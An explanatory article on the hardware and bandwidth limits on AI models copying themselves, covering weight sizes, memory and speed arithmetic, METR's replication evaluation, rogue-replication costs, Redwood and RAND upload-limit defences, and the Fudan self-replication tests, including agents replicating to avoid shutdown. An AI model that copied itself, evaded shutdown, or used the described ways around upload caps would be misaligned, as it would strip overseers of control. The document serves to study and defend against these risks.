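# Physical and bandwidth limits on AI models copying themselves across machines

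## What a model must move, store and run to copy itself

In AI safety research, self-replication means that an AI model, working as an agent, sets up a working copy of a model and its software on another machine without human help. Developers and outside evaluators have tested for this ability since 2023, mainly because a company can switch off a program in its own data centre but would have no single way to shut down copies on machines that nobody is monitoring.

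Most public debate about AI models copying themselves is about whether they are skilled enough or inclined to do it, but the size of the copy and the available hardware also limit what is possible. The copy has to travel over a network, fit into memory on the receiving machine, and run there fast enough to be useful. Simple arithmetic on these requirements rules out many scenarios, though fewer each year as files shrink and small models improve.

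### The parts of a copy

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training sets. People measure a model's size by its number of parameters, so a 27B model has 27 billion. The weights are stored in ordinary files, which anyone who has them can copy exactly. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, but developers of the largest commercial models generally keep the weights on servers they control and sell access instead.

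Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word. It processes all the tokens so far, produces one more, adds it to the end, and repeats. This loop only produces text, so the model needs a harness to act as an agent. A harness is software that runs the model's text as commands on a computer, feeds back the results, keeps notes, and continues until the task is finished.

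A copy has four parts: the weights, the inference software that loads them, the harness, and the instructions. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, used this list for tests at the research group Palisade and counted an attempt as a success only if the new installation answered requests. A copy that answers requests independently of the original is a replica. Its weights need not be those of the model that made the copy. In the Palisade tests, some of the models that did the copying were commercial models with no access to their own weights, and the model they copied was open-weight.

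Three of the four parts are small or easy to get. According to the Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators*, the text files that define one popular kind of agent take up around 50 kilobytes, which a slow home connection can send in a fiftieth of a second. Inference software runs from tens of megabytes to several gigabytes, and a new machine can usually download it from public servers. The software has to be compatible with the new machine's processor, but that obstacle looks fairly low by now. In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a 9B model could get inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tried.

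That leaves the weights, and nearly all of the physical difficulty comes from them.

### File size and transfer time

The size of a weight file follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits that each one occupies:

file size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter, which makes a 27B model 54 gigabytes (GB). Quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits at some cost in accuracy, brings the same model down to 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Sending the file then takes

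transfer time in seconds = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ network speed in bits per second

(The 8 is there because network companies quote bits and file sizes come in bytes. Forgetting it makes every transfer look eight times quicker than it is.)

The table applies both formulas to four models. The 119 GB model is Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that the Palisade group's agents copied between servers. The largest represents a frontier commercial model. Developers do not publish the sizes of such models, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, wrote that some are thought to exceed 5 trillion parameters. The 8 bits per parameter is an assumption.

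| Model | File size | At 20 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B at 4 bits | 4 GB | 27 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 27B at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 1 hour 30 minutes | 1 minute 48 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 13 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 5,000 GB (5 terabytes) | 23 days | 11 hours |

Twenty megabits a second is a reasonable estimate of a home connection's upload speed. The US Federal Communications Commission used that figure for uploads in the definition of broadband it adopted in 2024. Cable lines commonly upload at 10 to 40 megabits a second, while fibre lines may reach several hundred megabits or a gigabit. Data centres have much faster links. At 10 gigabits a second, even the 5-terabyte file transfers in 67 minutes.

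Most home lines receive data several times faster than they send it. As Zhou and Freeman point out, a replica of an open-weight model can download its weights again from a public hub instead of getting them from the machine that created it. A home line that receives at 100 megabits a second would download the 13.5 GB file in 18 minutes, while a neighbour would take an hour and a half to send it. Replicas of a model whose developer has never released the weights can't download them from a public hub.

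Real files are larger than the size formula predicts, because a "4-bit" file usually keeps some parameters at higher precision and also stores scaling factors for the rest. *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists exact sizes for 23 files in a format popular for running models at home. Its 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B is 17.6 GB, about 30% over the nominal figure, and the 8-bit version is 29.0 GB. The gap can be larger for very small models. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) ran a 4-bit 1B model from a 768 MB file, while the formula gives 500 MB. Transfers will therefore take longer than the times in the table, even if nothing else on the line slows them down.

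### Memory

A file on a disk does nothing until the machine loads it into memory. For a fast response that has to be the memory closest to the processor doing the work: on most machines with a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that handles the bulk of AI computation, this means the GPU's own memory. A replica needs room there for the weights and for a working store called the key-value cache:

memory needed = weights + key-value cache

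The cache exists to avoid repeated work. A language model is a stack of layers, and in each layer the model compares the newest token with the earlier ones. To do that it needs two sets of numbers for every earlier token, its keys and its values. Recomputing them for each new token would be very wasteful, so the inference software keeps them. Within a layer the keys and values come in several parallel groups, called heads, each holding a fixed count of numbers (the head dimension). Hence

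cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens of context × bytes per number

where the 2 covers keys and values. Llama 3 8B, an older open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and 8 key-value heads of dimension 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token of context costs 131,072 bytes. That sounds like nothing, but an agent's context fills up with command output, error messages and its own notes. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put this model's cache at 537 megabytes for about 4,000 tokens and 17.2 GB for about 128,000. The second figure is more than four times the size of the weights at 4 bits.

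Newer designs need much less memory for the cache. In Google's Gemma 4 models, most layers use only a limited window of recent tokens. Qiu and colleagues examined two of these models and found that assuming every layer uses all earlier tokens overstated the cache size by a factor of 10.7 to 13.7. The 26B version needs about 0.75 GB for 16,000 tokens, roughly a third of what the much smaller Llama model needs.

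The memory left after loading the weights limits how much context a machine can hold. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates this limit by dividing the leftover memory by the cache bytes per token. An 8B Llama model at 4 bits leaves 12 GB free on a 16 GB graphics card, enough for roughly 90,000 tokens, which is ample for an agent. Llama 3 70B at 16 bits does not fit on an 80 GB data-centre GPU, however short the context, because the weights alone take up 140 GB.

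By the same calculation, a 4 GB device has just enough memory to run a small model. SmolLM3, a 3B model, takes up 1.9 GB at about 4 bits per weight. If the operating system takes 1 GB, that leaves 1.1 GB for the cache, which uses 73,728 bytes per token, so around 15,000 tokens of context would fit. An agent can work within that limit, though it would have to discard or summarise its history quite often.

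### Writing speed

The speed of a model serving one user or one agent depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which is how fast the processor can read its own memory, rather than on how fast it can calculate. To write one token, the processor has to read every weight it uses. The next token depends on the one just written, so the processor has to read the weights again.

Singh works out how lopsided this is on an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The chip can do about 295 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Writing a single stream of text with 16-bit weights calls for about one operation per byte. The arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time, and a faster calculator would not help. So, for a single stream,

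tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

For a model that uses all its parameters on every token, the bytes read are just the weight file plus the cache. Some models are built differently. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters (the active ones) for each token, though the machine must still store all of them. Qiu and colleagues handle both cases with one expression:

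bytes read per token = file size × active parameters ÷ total parameters + key-value cache

They checked this against measurements on three machines, and ordinary mid-sized models ran very close to the ceiling. In their test, a MacBook Pro with Apple's M4 Max chip moved data at 380 GB a second. Dividing that by 17.6 GB gives a ceiling of 21.6 tokens a second for the 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B, and the laptop generated 20.5. An Nvidia RTX 5080, a gaming graphics card, generated 133 tokens a second from a 5.7 GB file of a 9B model, against a ceiling of 141.

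Mixture-of-experts models run much faster than their full size suggests because they use only some of their parameters for each token. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters in a 63 GB file, but only 5.7 billion are active, so the processor reads about 3 GB per token. A Mac Studio desktop generated 85 tokens a second with it, but could have managed only about 6 if it had to read the whole file for each token. Such a model is still as hard to move and store as its full size implies, so the difficulty of copying it across modest machines shifts from speed to memory.

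Shrinking a model's file can raise its actual speed by much less than it raises the ceiling. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the 17.6 GB version of the 27B model with a 7.3 GB one, the MacBook's ceiling rose from about 22 to 52 tokens a second, but its measured speed rose only from 20.5 to 23.6, presumably because unpacking heavily compressed numbers takes extra work. The RTX 5080 came closer to its ceiling with the smaller file, reaching 77 tokens a second out of a possible 110.

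The bound also applies only to writing. When a model reads a prompt, the processor can handle many tokens for each pass over the weights, so calculating speed matters. The MacBook read prompts at about 225 tokens a second with the 27B model, eleven times its writing speed. Even so, an agent that has just received 16,000 tokens of log files would wait more than a minute before writing anything. The bound also applies to each stream separately. Singh notes that a machine running several agents at once reads the weights once per step for all of them, so each extra agent adds only its own cache. A replica with spare memory could therefore do much more total work on the same hardware by splitting a task among several agents.

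A longer context also slows generation somewhat. For one 8B model profiled in *Where Activation Sparsity and KV-Cache Sparsity Cross in LLM Decoding* (2026), the KV cache made up 0.5% of the data the processor read at 512 tokens of context and 24% at about 32,000.

A model runs much more slowly when it doesn't fit in the graphics card's fast memory. In *Silicon Showdown* (2026), an RTX 5090 card with 32 GB generated 151 tokens a second with a 30B model that fitted. With a 4-bit 70B model, about a quarter of the weights spilled over into the computer's main memory, and the speed fell to between 2 and 4 tokens a second. Moving those weights to the card accounts for most of the slowdown. The 70B model is about 38 GB, so about 10 GB has to move to the card for each token, over a connection that carries at most about 64 GB a second. That limits the speed to about 6 tokens a second, however fast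 the card is.

There is no fixed threshold below which a model generates text too slowly to copy itself, but agents generate a lot of text. If installing a copy took 50,000 tokens of commands and reasoning (an invented but plausible figure), generating them would take 42 minutes at 20 tokens a second and over four and a half hours at 3.

### Which models fit on which machines

The next table pairs the four models from the transfer table with five machines. The figures for the two data-centre GPUs come from Patel and Singh, and those for the laptop and the graphics card come from measurements by Qiu and colleagues. The television box is the off-brand Android kind that Anthropic bought for its experiments, which Nolan describes as costing about $55 and having 4 GB of memory. Its memory bandwidth is a rounded estimate of 10 GB a second, which may be too high. A 32-bit memory connection making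 3.2 billion transfers a second peaks at 12.8 GB a second, and cheap boxes may well be slower.

Each entry under a model is either an upper limit on tokens per second with an empty context or the number of GPUs needed to hold the weights alone.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth (GB a second) | 8B, 4 GB | 27B, 13.5 GB | 122B, 119 GB | 5 trillion, 5,000 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 (data centre) | 192 GB | 8,000 | 2,000 | 590 | 820 | 27 GPUs |
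| Nvidia H100 (data centre) | 80 GB | 3,350 | 840 | 250 | 2 GPUs | 63 GPUs |
| MacBook Pro, M4 Max (laptop) | 64 GB | 380 | 95 | 28 | does not fit | does not fit |
| Nvidia RTX 5080 (consumer GPU) | 16 GB | 801 | 200 | 59, barely fits | does not fit | does not fit |
| Android television box | 4 GB | about 10 | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit | does not fit |

The highest speed estimates may be too high, because with a faster chip and fewer bytes per token, a larger share of the time goes to work other than reading weights. On the RTX 5080, a 3B model reached about three quarters of its ceiling, and one small mixture-of-experts model reached only half. The figure of 820 for the 122B model, which has 10 billion active parameters, is probably far too high. A quarter of that speed would still be plenty for an agent, so the overestimate hardly matters here.

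Memory is the first limit on the television box. The 8B model's weights would fill the entire 4 GB and leave nothing for the operating system, but a model of perhaps 1B to 4B parameters would fit. Saxton ran the 768-megabyte model on a single-board computer with the same amount of memory. A memory bandwidth of 10 GB a second limits a model of that size to 13 tokens a second, and the 3B model to about 5. A slow home line could deliver either file in under 15 minutes, so finding a model this small that can do the job is harder than transferring it.

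At its nominal size of 13.5 GB, the 27B model would fit on the consumer graphics card with a little room for context, but the actual file is 17.6 GB and does not fit. The card's owner has to either use a version with about 3 bits per parameter, which takes 13.1 GB, or buy a 32 GB card. The consumer card ran the 3-bit version at 56 tokens a second, so speed is not an obstacle once the weights are loaded.

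The MacBook, by contrast, has room for the 27B model with tens of gigabytes to spare and generates a usable 20 tokens a second, so the slowest step in copying the model from one home to another would be the upload, at just under two hours for the real file. But the upload happens only once per copy, whereas slow generation delays everything the replica does afterwards. The MacBook is also an expensive laptop. A more ordinary one, with two channels of DDR5-5600 memory, has a peak memory bandwidth of 90 GB a second, which would limit it to about 5 tokens a second on that file, assuming it had enough memory to load it.

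The main obstacle to copying the 119 GB model is finding a suitable machine. The transfer takes a quarter of an hour between two well-connected servers, but the target needs a B200 GPU or two H100s to run the model. Patel and Singh put the price of one H100 at $25,000 to $30,000. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, which limits where the model could copy itself far more than file size does.

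A 5-trillion-parameter model meets almost none of the requirements for copying itself outside a data centre. Sending it from a home connection would take 23 days. Inside the industry's own networks the transfer takes hours or less, and the main limit is getting the 27 B200s needed to hold the model, without any room for context. The chips alone cost about $800,000 to $1.1 million. They would also need very fast links to one another, because generating each token uses all of them. Such hardware exists in quantity, but in clusters whose owners closely monitor what runs on them.

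## Early threat models and upload limits, 2023 to 2025

When researchers first measured how close AI models were to copying themselves, bandwidth and memory hardly mattered, because the agents of 2023 failed at much simpler tasks. As models improved, two questions about hardware became more important: how many machines a population of escaped copies could afford, and whether the size of the largest models could prevent their weights from being copied out of the data centre.

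### METR's 2023 evaluation

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran the first of these evaluations under its earlier name, ARC Evals. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, set out to measure "autonomous replication and adaptation". By their definition, a system has this ability to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

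- make money, for example through freelance work or crime
- use money or other resources to get more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another

METR deliberately did not include getting the weights out of the developer's data centre among the four abilities. Someone might leak or steal the weights, and a model with those abilities would then be dangerous without having had to escape. The definition therefore covers only how a model would fare once it was outside. File size matters most to the separate question of how hard it would be to get out.

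METR wrote twelve tasks, all meant to be easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that can replicate should pass most or all of them, so failing them all is good evidence that an agent can't replicate, while passing them is much weaker evidence that it can. Three of the four agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 (one on a pre-release version) and the fourth on Anthropic's Claude 1.3. The simplest agent could only run commands and write out its reasoning. The others could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to new agents. All four reached their models through the companies' paid interfaces, so none had access to its own weights.

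A human overseer monitored the runs and intercepted messages to real people. When a model refused a task, the overseer replaced the refusal with a statement that the model would go ahead, because METR wanted to measure the model's ability rather than its willingness.

Nine of the 48 runs succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system, two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read stories. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks.

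Three of those eight tasks were parts of self-replication. In the first, the agent had to install GPT-J, an open-weight 6B model, on a rented server. The weights take up 12 GB at 16 bits, which fits easily on a single data-centre GPU, and the agent had an account to pay with. One agent got as far as renting a large server and downloading relevant code. Another never considered renting a smaller server, and a third failed to save the key it needed to log in. The second task was to write a new agent. One agent's program contained the same marker that its harness used to detect the end of a command, so the agent cut itself off. The third task was to make sure the agent's harness would restart after a crash. The Claude agent guessed wrongly where the harness was, then tested its script with a command that would have shut the agent down if the real harness had been on that machine.

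Hardware caused none of these failures. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the four agents were far from capable of replicating, but would not say the same of the next generation, by which they meant models trained with perhaps 100 times the effective computing power. Their one concrete reason was that the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few tasks that the pre-release version had failed, although nobody had trained it for replication.

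METR's evaluation also tested the parts of the replication process separately. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) points out that METR never ran the whole process from start to finish. Later tests did, starting in December 2024.

### What a rogue population would cost

In November 2024 METR turned to what might happen after a capable model escaped human control, in its "rogue replication" threat model. Air and colleagues credit this work with defining agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites METR's work for the abilities involved: acquiring computing power, copying weights to new servers, and adapting to shutdown attempts.

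In such a scenario, the weights first get outside the developer's control. A running copy then earns or steals enough money to rent or buy more GPUs, installs further copies on them, and keeps those copies running while people try to find them. How large the population could grow depends heavily on the cost of each replica. The next table gives estimates of that cost, based on the hardware needs and H100 price given earlier and an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour. It leaves out servers, electricity and networking, which would add to the cost of buying GPUs.

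| Copied model | H100s per replica | Price of the GPUs | Replicas for $10 million | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B at 4 bits | 1 | $25,000 to $30,000 | 333 to 400 | $60 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | $50,000 to $60,000 | 167 to 200 | $120 |
| 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 63 | $1.6 million to $1.9 million | 5 or 6 | $3,780 |

A replica of the smallest model would have to earn $60 a day to cover its GPU rental, and a replica of the largest would have to earn 63 times as much. This ratio overstates the large model's disadvantage, since a stronger model can presumably do better-paid work. But the large model also needs all 63 GPUs before it can earn anything.

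Money is only one obstacle to a rogue AI getting computing power. A cloud company can close an account, and it may ask who the customer is. Buying GPUs avoids the cloud company, but someone has to install, power and repair them, so the AI would have to hire or deceive people. Stolen computing power costs nothing, but the owner may notice that an expensive machine has slowed down. A rogue population doing honest work would also earn less because it would be competing with companies that run equally good models on far more GPUs.

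*The Closing Window* is less reassuring about hardware. It says frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on a cluster that nobody monitors. This is plausible for a model with human backers, because a buyer with $2 million could put 63 GPUs in a private building. It would be much harder for a model acting alone, at least one with the largest weights.

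All of this assumes that the weights are already outside the data centre. If the developer keeps them private, they first have to leave it, and their size helps the defender at that stage.

### The arithmetic of upload limits

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, first posted in February 2024, made the most detailed public case for using size as a defence. Redwood is an AI safety research group. Its argument rests on a simple mismatch: the weights of a frontier model are an enormous file, while the text that the model writes for customers takes up very little space. A developer could therefore cap the total data leaving its servers at a level that allows normal service but makes copying the weights take years, even for an intruder who has full control of the machines. The calculation is

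days to copy the weights out = weight size ÷ (data leaving per day × share of it the intruder can use)

Suppose an intruder wants only a 4-bit copy of the 5-trillion-parameter model's weights, which is 2,500 GB, and the model produces 10 billion words a day. That figure was Redwood's estimate for GPT-4 at the time, a tenth of the 100 billion words a day that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reported for the whole company. An English word with its space takes about 6 bytes, so a day's text comes to 60 GB. An intruder who could replace all of that text with weights would need 42 days, and one who could replace only a tenth of it would need more than a year.

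Redwood proposes to widen the gap by compressing the legitimate text. The developer would put a weaker model, one it could afford to lose, both inside and outside the protected data centre. Both copies of the weaker model predict each token of the strong model's answer, so the data centre has to send only enough information to correct the predictions. With a method called arithmetic coding,

bits sent for a token = −log₂(probability that the weaker model gave it)

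A token takes 1 bit to encode if the weaker model assigned it a probability of 50%, about 0.1 bits at 93%, and about 10 bits at one in a thousand. Redwood tried this on small open research models and got below 1 bit per token on average. Redwood thought an average of 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

At 1 bit per token, 10 billion words (about 13 billion tokens) take up 1.7 GB instead of 60 GB. The next table shows how long copying the 2,500 GB would take at 10 billion words a day and at 1 trillion, which is equivalent to a billion people each receiving a thousand words a day.

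| Words per day | Form | Data per day | Time if the intruder uses all of it | Time if the intruder uses a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | plain text | 60 GB | 42 days | 14 months |
| 10 billion | compressed | 1.7 GB | 4 years | 41 years |
| 1 trillion | plain text | 6,000 GB | 10 hours | 4 days |
| 1 trillion | compressed | 167 GB | 15 days | 5 months |

The share of outgoing traffic that an intruder could use matters as much as compression does. Redwood expects it to be small, since taking over most of a busy service's traffic for months without anyone noticing would be hard. Customers' prompts don't count towards the upload total because they are incoming. The developer can also keep much of what the model writes inside the building, including its intermediate reasoning and any draft answers it discards. Researchers who use the model heavily could work in an adjoining facility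 with its own limit.

Redwood suggests enforcing the cap with several independent monitors on each outgoing cable, built from different hardware so that one flaw would not defeat them all. It also suggests using cables too slow to carry the full weights quickly, in case the monitoring fails. Staff would be searched when leaving, since someone could also carry the weights out.

### Would the ratio stay favourable?

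The proposal depends on the best models writing only a moderate amount of text for their size, which Redwood expects because of the economics of training. Under a widely used rule of thumb from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" research, a developer gets the most capability from its training budget by using about 20 tokens per parameter. A company that expected its best model to write vastly more text than the model had read in training would probably do better to spend more on training. Redwood concludes that the lifetime output of a company's best model should be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, before compression.

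It then applies the idea to a hypothetical GPT-6, assuming that GPT-4's weights occupy 1 terabyte and that each generation is ten times larger, which puts GPT-6 at 100 terabytes. If this model wrote a 100,000-token book for every person on Earth, it would produce 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

That result is sensitive to both assumptions. At 1 bit per token, close to what Redwood's experiment achieved, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. Models also seem to have grown more slowly than Redwood assumed. The 5-terabyte file used earlier to represent a 2026 frontier model is a twentieth of the size Redwood assumed. Even at 0.1 bits per token, the compressed books would be twice the size of that file.

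In its post, Redwood estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that limits and compression would be a useful line of defence even without guaranteeing this. The post's author was not a security expert and had not had experts review it.

### RAND's caps and Anthropic's controls

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US policy research organisation RAND, included upload limits in a much broader security plan. It drew on interviews with more than 30 experts and set out five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. Limits on output begin at the third level, which is designed to withstand criminal groups and disloyal employees. One option at this level is to let researchers run any code they like on the weights, provided that the total output stays below, for example,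 1% of the weights' size per year.

RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 GB a year, which is about 0.35% of a 1-terabyte model. (RAND equates the hourly figure with about 100 bits a second, but it is 111 bytes, or nearly 900 bits, a second.) RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could have a monthly quota of 1 GB, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, and 50 compromised accounts would need 20 months. If the terabyte held 16-bit weights and the thieves settled for a 4-bit copy, the 50 accounts would need five months. The quota therefore protects the weights only if the developer also enforces the cap on the total across accounts.

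The fourth level, intended to stop most operations by state-backed hackers, covers every connection out of the protected site. Hardware would limit the total sent each year to perhaps 5% of the weights' size, though RAND says this figure needs more research. RAND also advises developers to calculate the limit from a 4-bit copy. For the 5-trillion-parameter model, 5% of 2,500 GB is 125 GB a year, or 0.34 GB a day. Even the smaller service in the table would send five times that much with its text compressed, and the larger one nearly 500 times as much. RAND allows for several protected sites, each with its own copy, so a developer could divide the traffic among them. Five sites would be manageable, but copies at five hundred would be much harder to protect, and an intruder who reached many of the sites could take a small part of the weights from each.

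RAND's figures are examples, and it recommends a wider safety margin than the 4-bit calculation gives, treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory because a partial or reduced copy might still be dangerous. This would lower the cap in the example to 25 GB a year. Some experts told RAND that output limits were extremely useful and hardly interfered with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to normal use. Both could be right about different systems, because a research server can operate under a cap that would be too tight for a popular public service.

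A year later, Anthropic had begun to use the idea. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under a stronger set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing bandwidth among more than 100 new security controls. The company called these limits preliminary and singled them out as experimental, whereas many of the other controls followed established practice. It gave no figure for the bandwidth limits.

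Anthropic's upload limits rely partly on detection. Unusual outgoing traffic can alert the security systems, which can then block it, so the limits only have to slow a theft enough for someone to catch it. The company expected the limits would eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to remove the weights undetected, even from systems an attacker had otherwise largely compromised. Setting limits had already helped the company by forcing it to work out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic added that it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

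ASL-3 covers only attackers who are people or organisations, and it excludes the most capable state hackers and insiders with deep access. It does not list a model trying to send out its own weights. The same bandwidth limit would also slow such a model, because a cable's capacity does not depend on who is sending.

### Objections to relying on size

Growth in legitimate traffic is the most obvious problem. A hundredfold increase in use divides every time in the table by a hundred, and a company is unlikely to turn customers away to prevent this. Compression and keeping reasoning inside the building would offset some of the effect. Redwood also concedes that its argument works best for a company's most capable model. Developers often train smaller models for longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests, so that they are cheap to run at very high volume. These models write far more tokens than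 they have parameters, so upload limits protect them much less.

Smaller weights create a worse problem than heavier traffic. Under RAND's example cap of 125 GB a year, an intruder who could use the whole allowance would need 20 years to copy out a 4-bit version of the 5-trillion-parameter model, but only 51 days to copy out the 17.6 GB file of the 27B model. An intruder might also compress or disguise the weights to get more of them past a limit. The defender can lower the cap or allow a larger safety margin, but the text sent to customers leaves less and less room to do so. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that the approach may "cease to be tenable" if much smaller models become dangerous.

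An intruder could also try to train a small imitation of the model inside the data centre and take that instead. Redwood replies that this would occupy many GPUs for a long time, which the owner should notice, and would save the intruder little compared with training a model elsewhere. That seems right for a copy of roughly equal ability, but it is less convincing if a much weaker copy would do.

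Someone who controls the developer's servers can also run the model there, without the developer's monitoring, instead of stealing the weights. An upload limit would not prevent this, though it would restrict how much the model could send out. Redwood considers this far less harmful than a full theft. The developer can still turn the machines off, which is a strong reason to value the limit as a defense against self-replication even after an intruder has got in.

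RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a follow-up to the weight study, covers the leak of techniques that improve AI systems. Such knowledge is harder to contain than weights because a person can pass on some techniques in a short conversation, which an upload limit would not prevent. However, a rival would still have to pay for the training run, so a leaked technique does not immediately give anyone a working copy.

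Upload limits do not help once a model's weights are public. RAND says there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of an open-weight model. *The Closing Window* says there is some chance of stopping the spread if only a limited group has received the weights, but very little once thousands of people have downloaded them. As examples of the extreme options that remain against a dangerous model that can replicate, it cites high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, both of which a 2025 RAND report considered.

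Upload limits also require a single operator to control every outgoing line. They would not apply to replicas moving between ordinary homes and offices, where defenders could at best look for unusually large transfers.

### Replication in company policies

While researchers were working out these limits, companies were changing how much weight they gave to replication. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to specified abilities. According to Air and colleagues, autonomous replication was one of the abilities that would trigger ASL-3. Anthropic's interpretation of METR's idea put more emphasis on attack. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports that Anthropic asked whether a model could make meaningful progress at gathering resources, exploiting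 software flaws, deceiving people and surviving without human help.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy made replication a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require ASL-3. Anthropic introduced its bandwidth limits the following May because of weapons risk rather than replication. It could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it wanted to protect the model's weights.

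OpenAI made a similar change in the second version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets which risks it must assess before a release. It moved replication from the tracked category to a research category. Air and colleagues note that a model's ability to replicate therefore no longer determines whether OpenAI can release it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. Ten weeks later, Air and colleagues published their tests of models copying weights from one server to another.

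## First copying tests, December 2024 to 2025

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University published the first test in which an AI agent had to carry out the whole copying process, from finding its own files to starting a working replica. A year earlier, METR's agents had failed to install a 6-billion-parameter model on a rented server. The Fudan agents ran on open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters and often copied themselves, though under much easier conditions than METR's.

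### Two models, ten attempts each

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. They chose open-weight models because an agent running on a commercial model such as OpenAI's o1 could copy only its harness, and the original and the copy would both stop working as soon as OpenAI switched off the server running the model.

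To succeed, an agent had to create a replica that kept running and could do everything the original could. In practice, it had to start a second copy of both the inference software and the harness. The Fudan harness made the model write down, at every step, what it had learned, what it still lacked, and its next three moves. Pan and colleagues describe this extra planning as their only real change to the methods of OpenAI and Google, whose own tests had shown little ability to replicate.

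The researchers began with two computers on a local network, each with mid-range GPUs. They quantized the models to 4 bits, which reduces the weights to about 35 GB for Llama and 36 GB for Qwen. The largest consumer graphics card then had 24 GB of memory, so each computer presumably had at least two cards. An agent copied itself from one computer to the other, and the replica ran independently. The paper gives no transfer time or number of attempts for this stage, but an ordinary gigabit network would transfer the Qwen weights in about five minutes.

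For safety, the researchers then moved to a single isolated machine with eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs, which had room for the original and the replica at full precision. At 16 bits per parameter, two copies of Qwen need 291 GB, and eight A100s hold 320 or 640 GB depending on the version. The researchers told the model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device" without explaining how. They reset the machine after each attempt.

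In the study's headline results, Qwen succeeded in nine of ten attempts and Llama in five of ten. Both results come from the second set-up, in which nothing left the machine. With only ten attempts, a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81% could plausibly have succeeded five times, and the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

In three attempts, Llama never worked out how to replicate. Its mistakes included overlooking that the replica needed a running model of its own and starting a dummy server in the model's place. In one failed attempt, an agent suspected that its own model server was interfering with the replica and shut it down, which also stopped the agent. Neither model refused the instruction in any of the 20 attempts.

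Pan and colleagues also tried two harder variants. In one, a program written by the researchers prompted the agent to copy itself when someone was about to shut it down. In the other, the agent had to pass the instruction to replicate on to its replica. Both variants worked at least once, but the paper gives no success rates for them.

### Whether the weights moved

The paper includes the log of one successful Qwen attempt. The agent began at 17:33 on 7 November 2024 and was still working 25 minutes and more than 30 steps later. It spent over four minutes checking whether a network port was free, because the standard tools were missing and it kept making syntax errors in the substitute it wrote. Then it copied its files to a new folder, tried to start the replica, read the error message, supplied whatever was missing, and tried again.

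The copying itself took about a second. The agent issued its command at 17:39:48 and had the result at 17:39:49, although the weights alone occupy 145 GB. Ten minutes later the replica's model server loaded those weights at roughly 0.8 GB a second. At that speed, duplicating the files would have taken more than three minutes. So the command almost certainly did not duplicate them, and the replica probably loaded the same weight files that the original was using. (A folder can contain a link to files stored elsewhere, and copying a link is practically instant.)

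The attempt still meets the study's definition, since the replica had its own model in GPU memory. But it tested whether the agent could install and start software, and hardly tested whether it could move a large file. The earlier run between two computers is better evidence of the agent's ability to move large files, though the paper describes it in only a few sentences.
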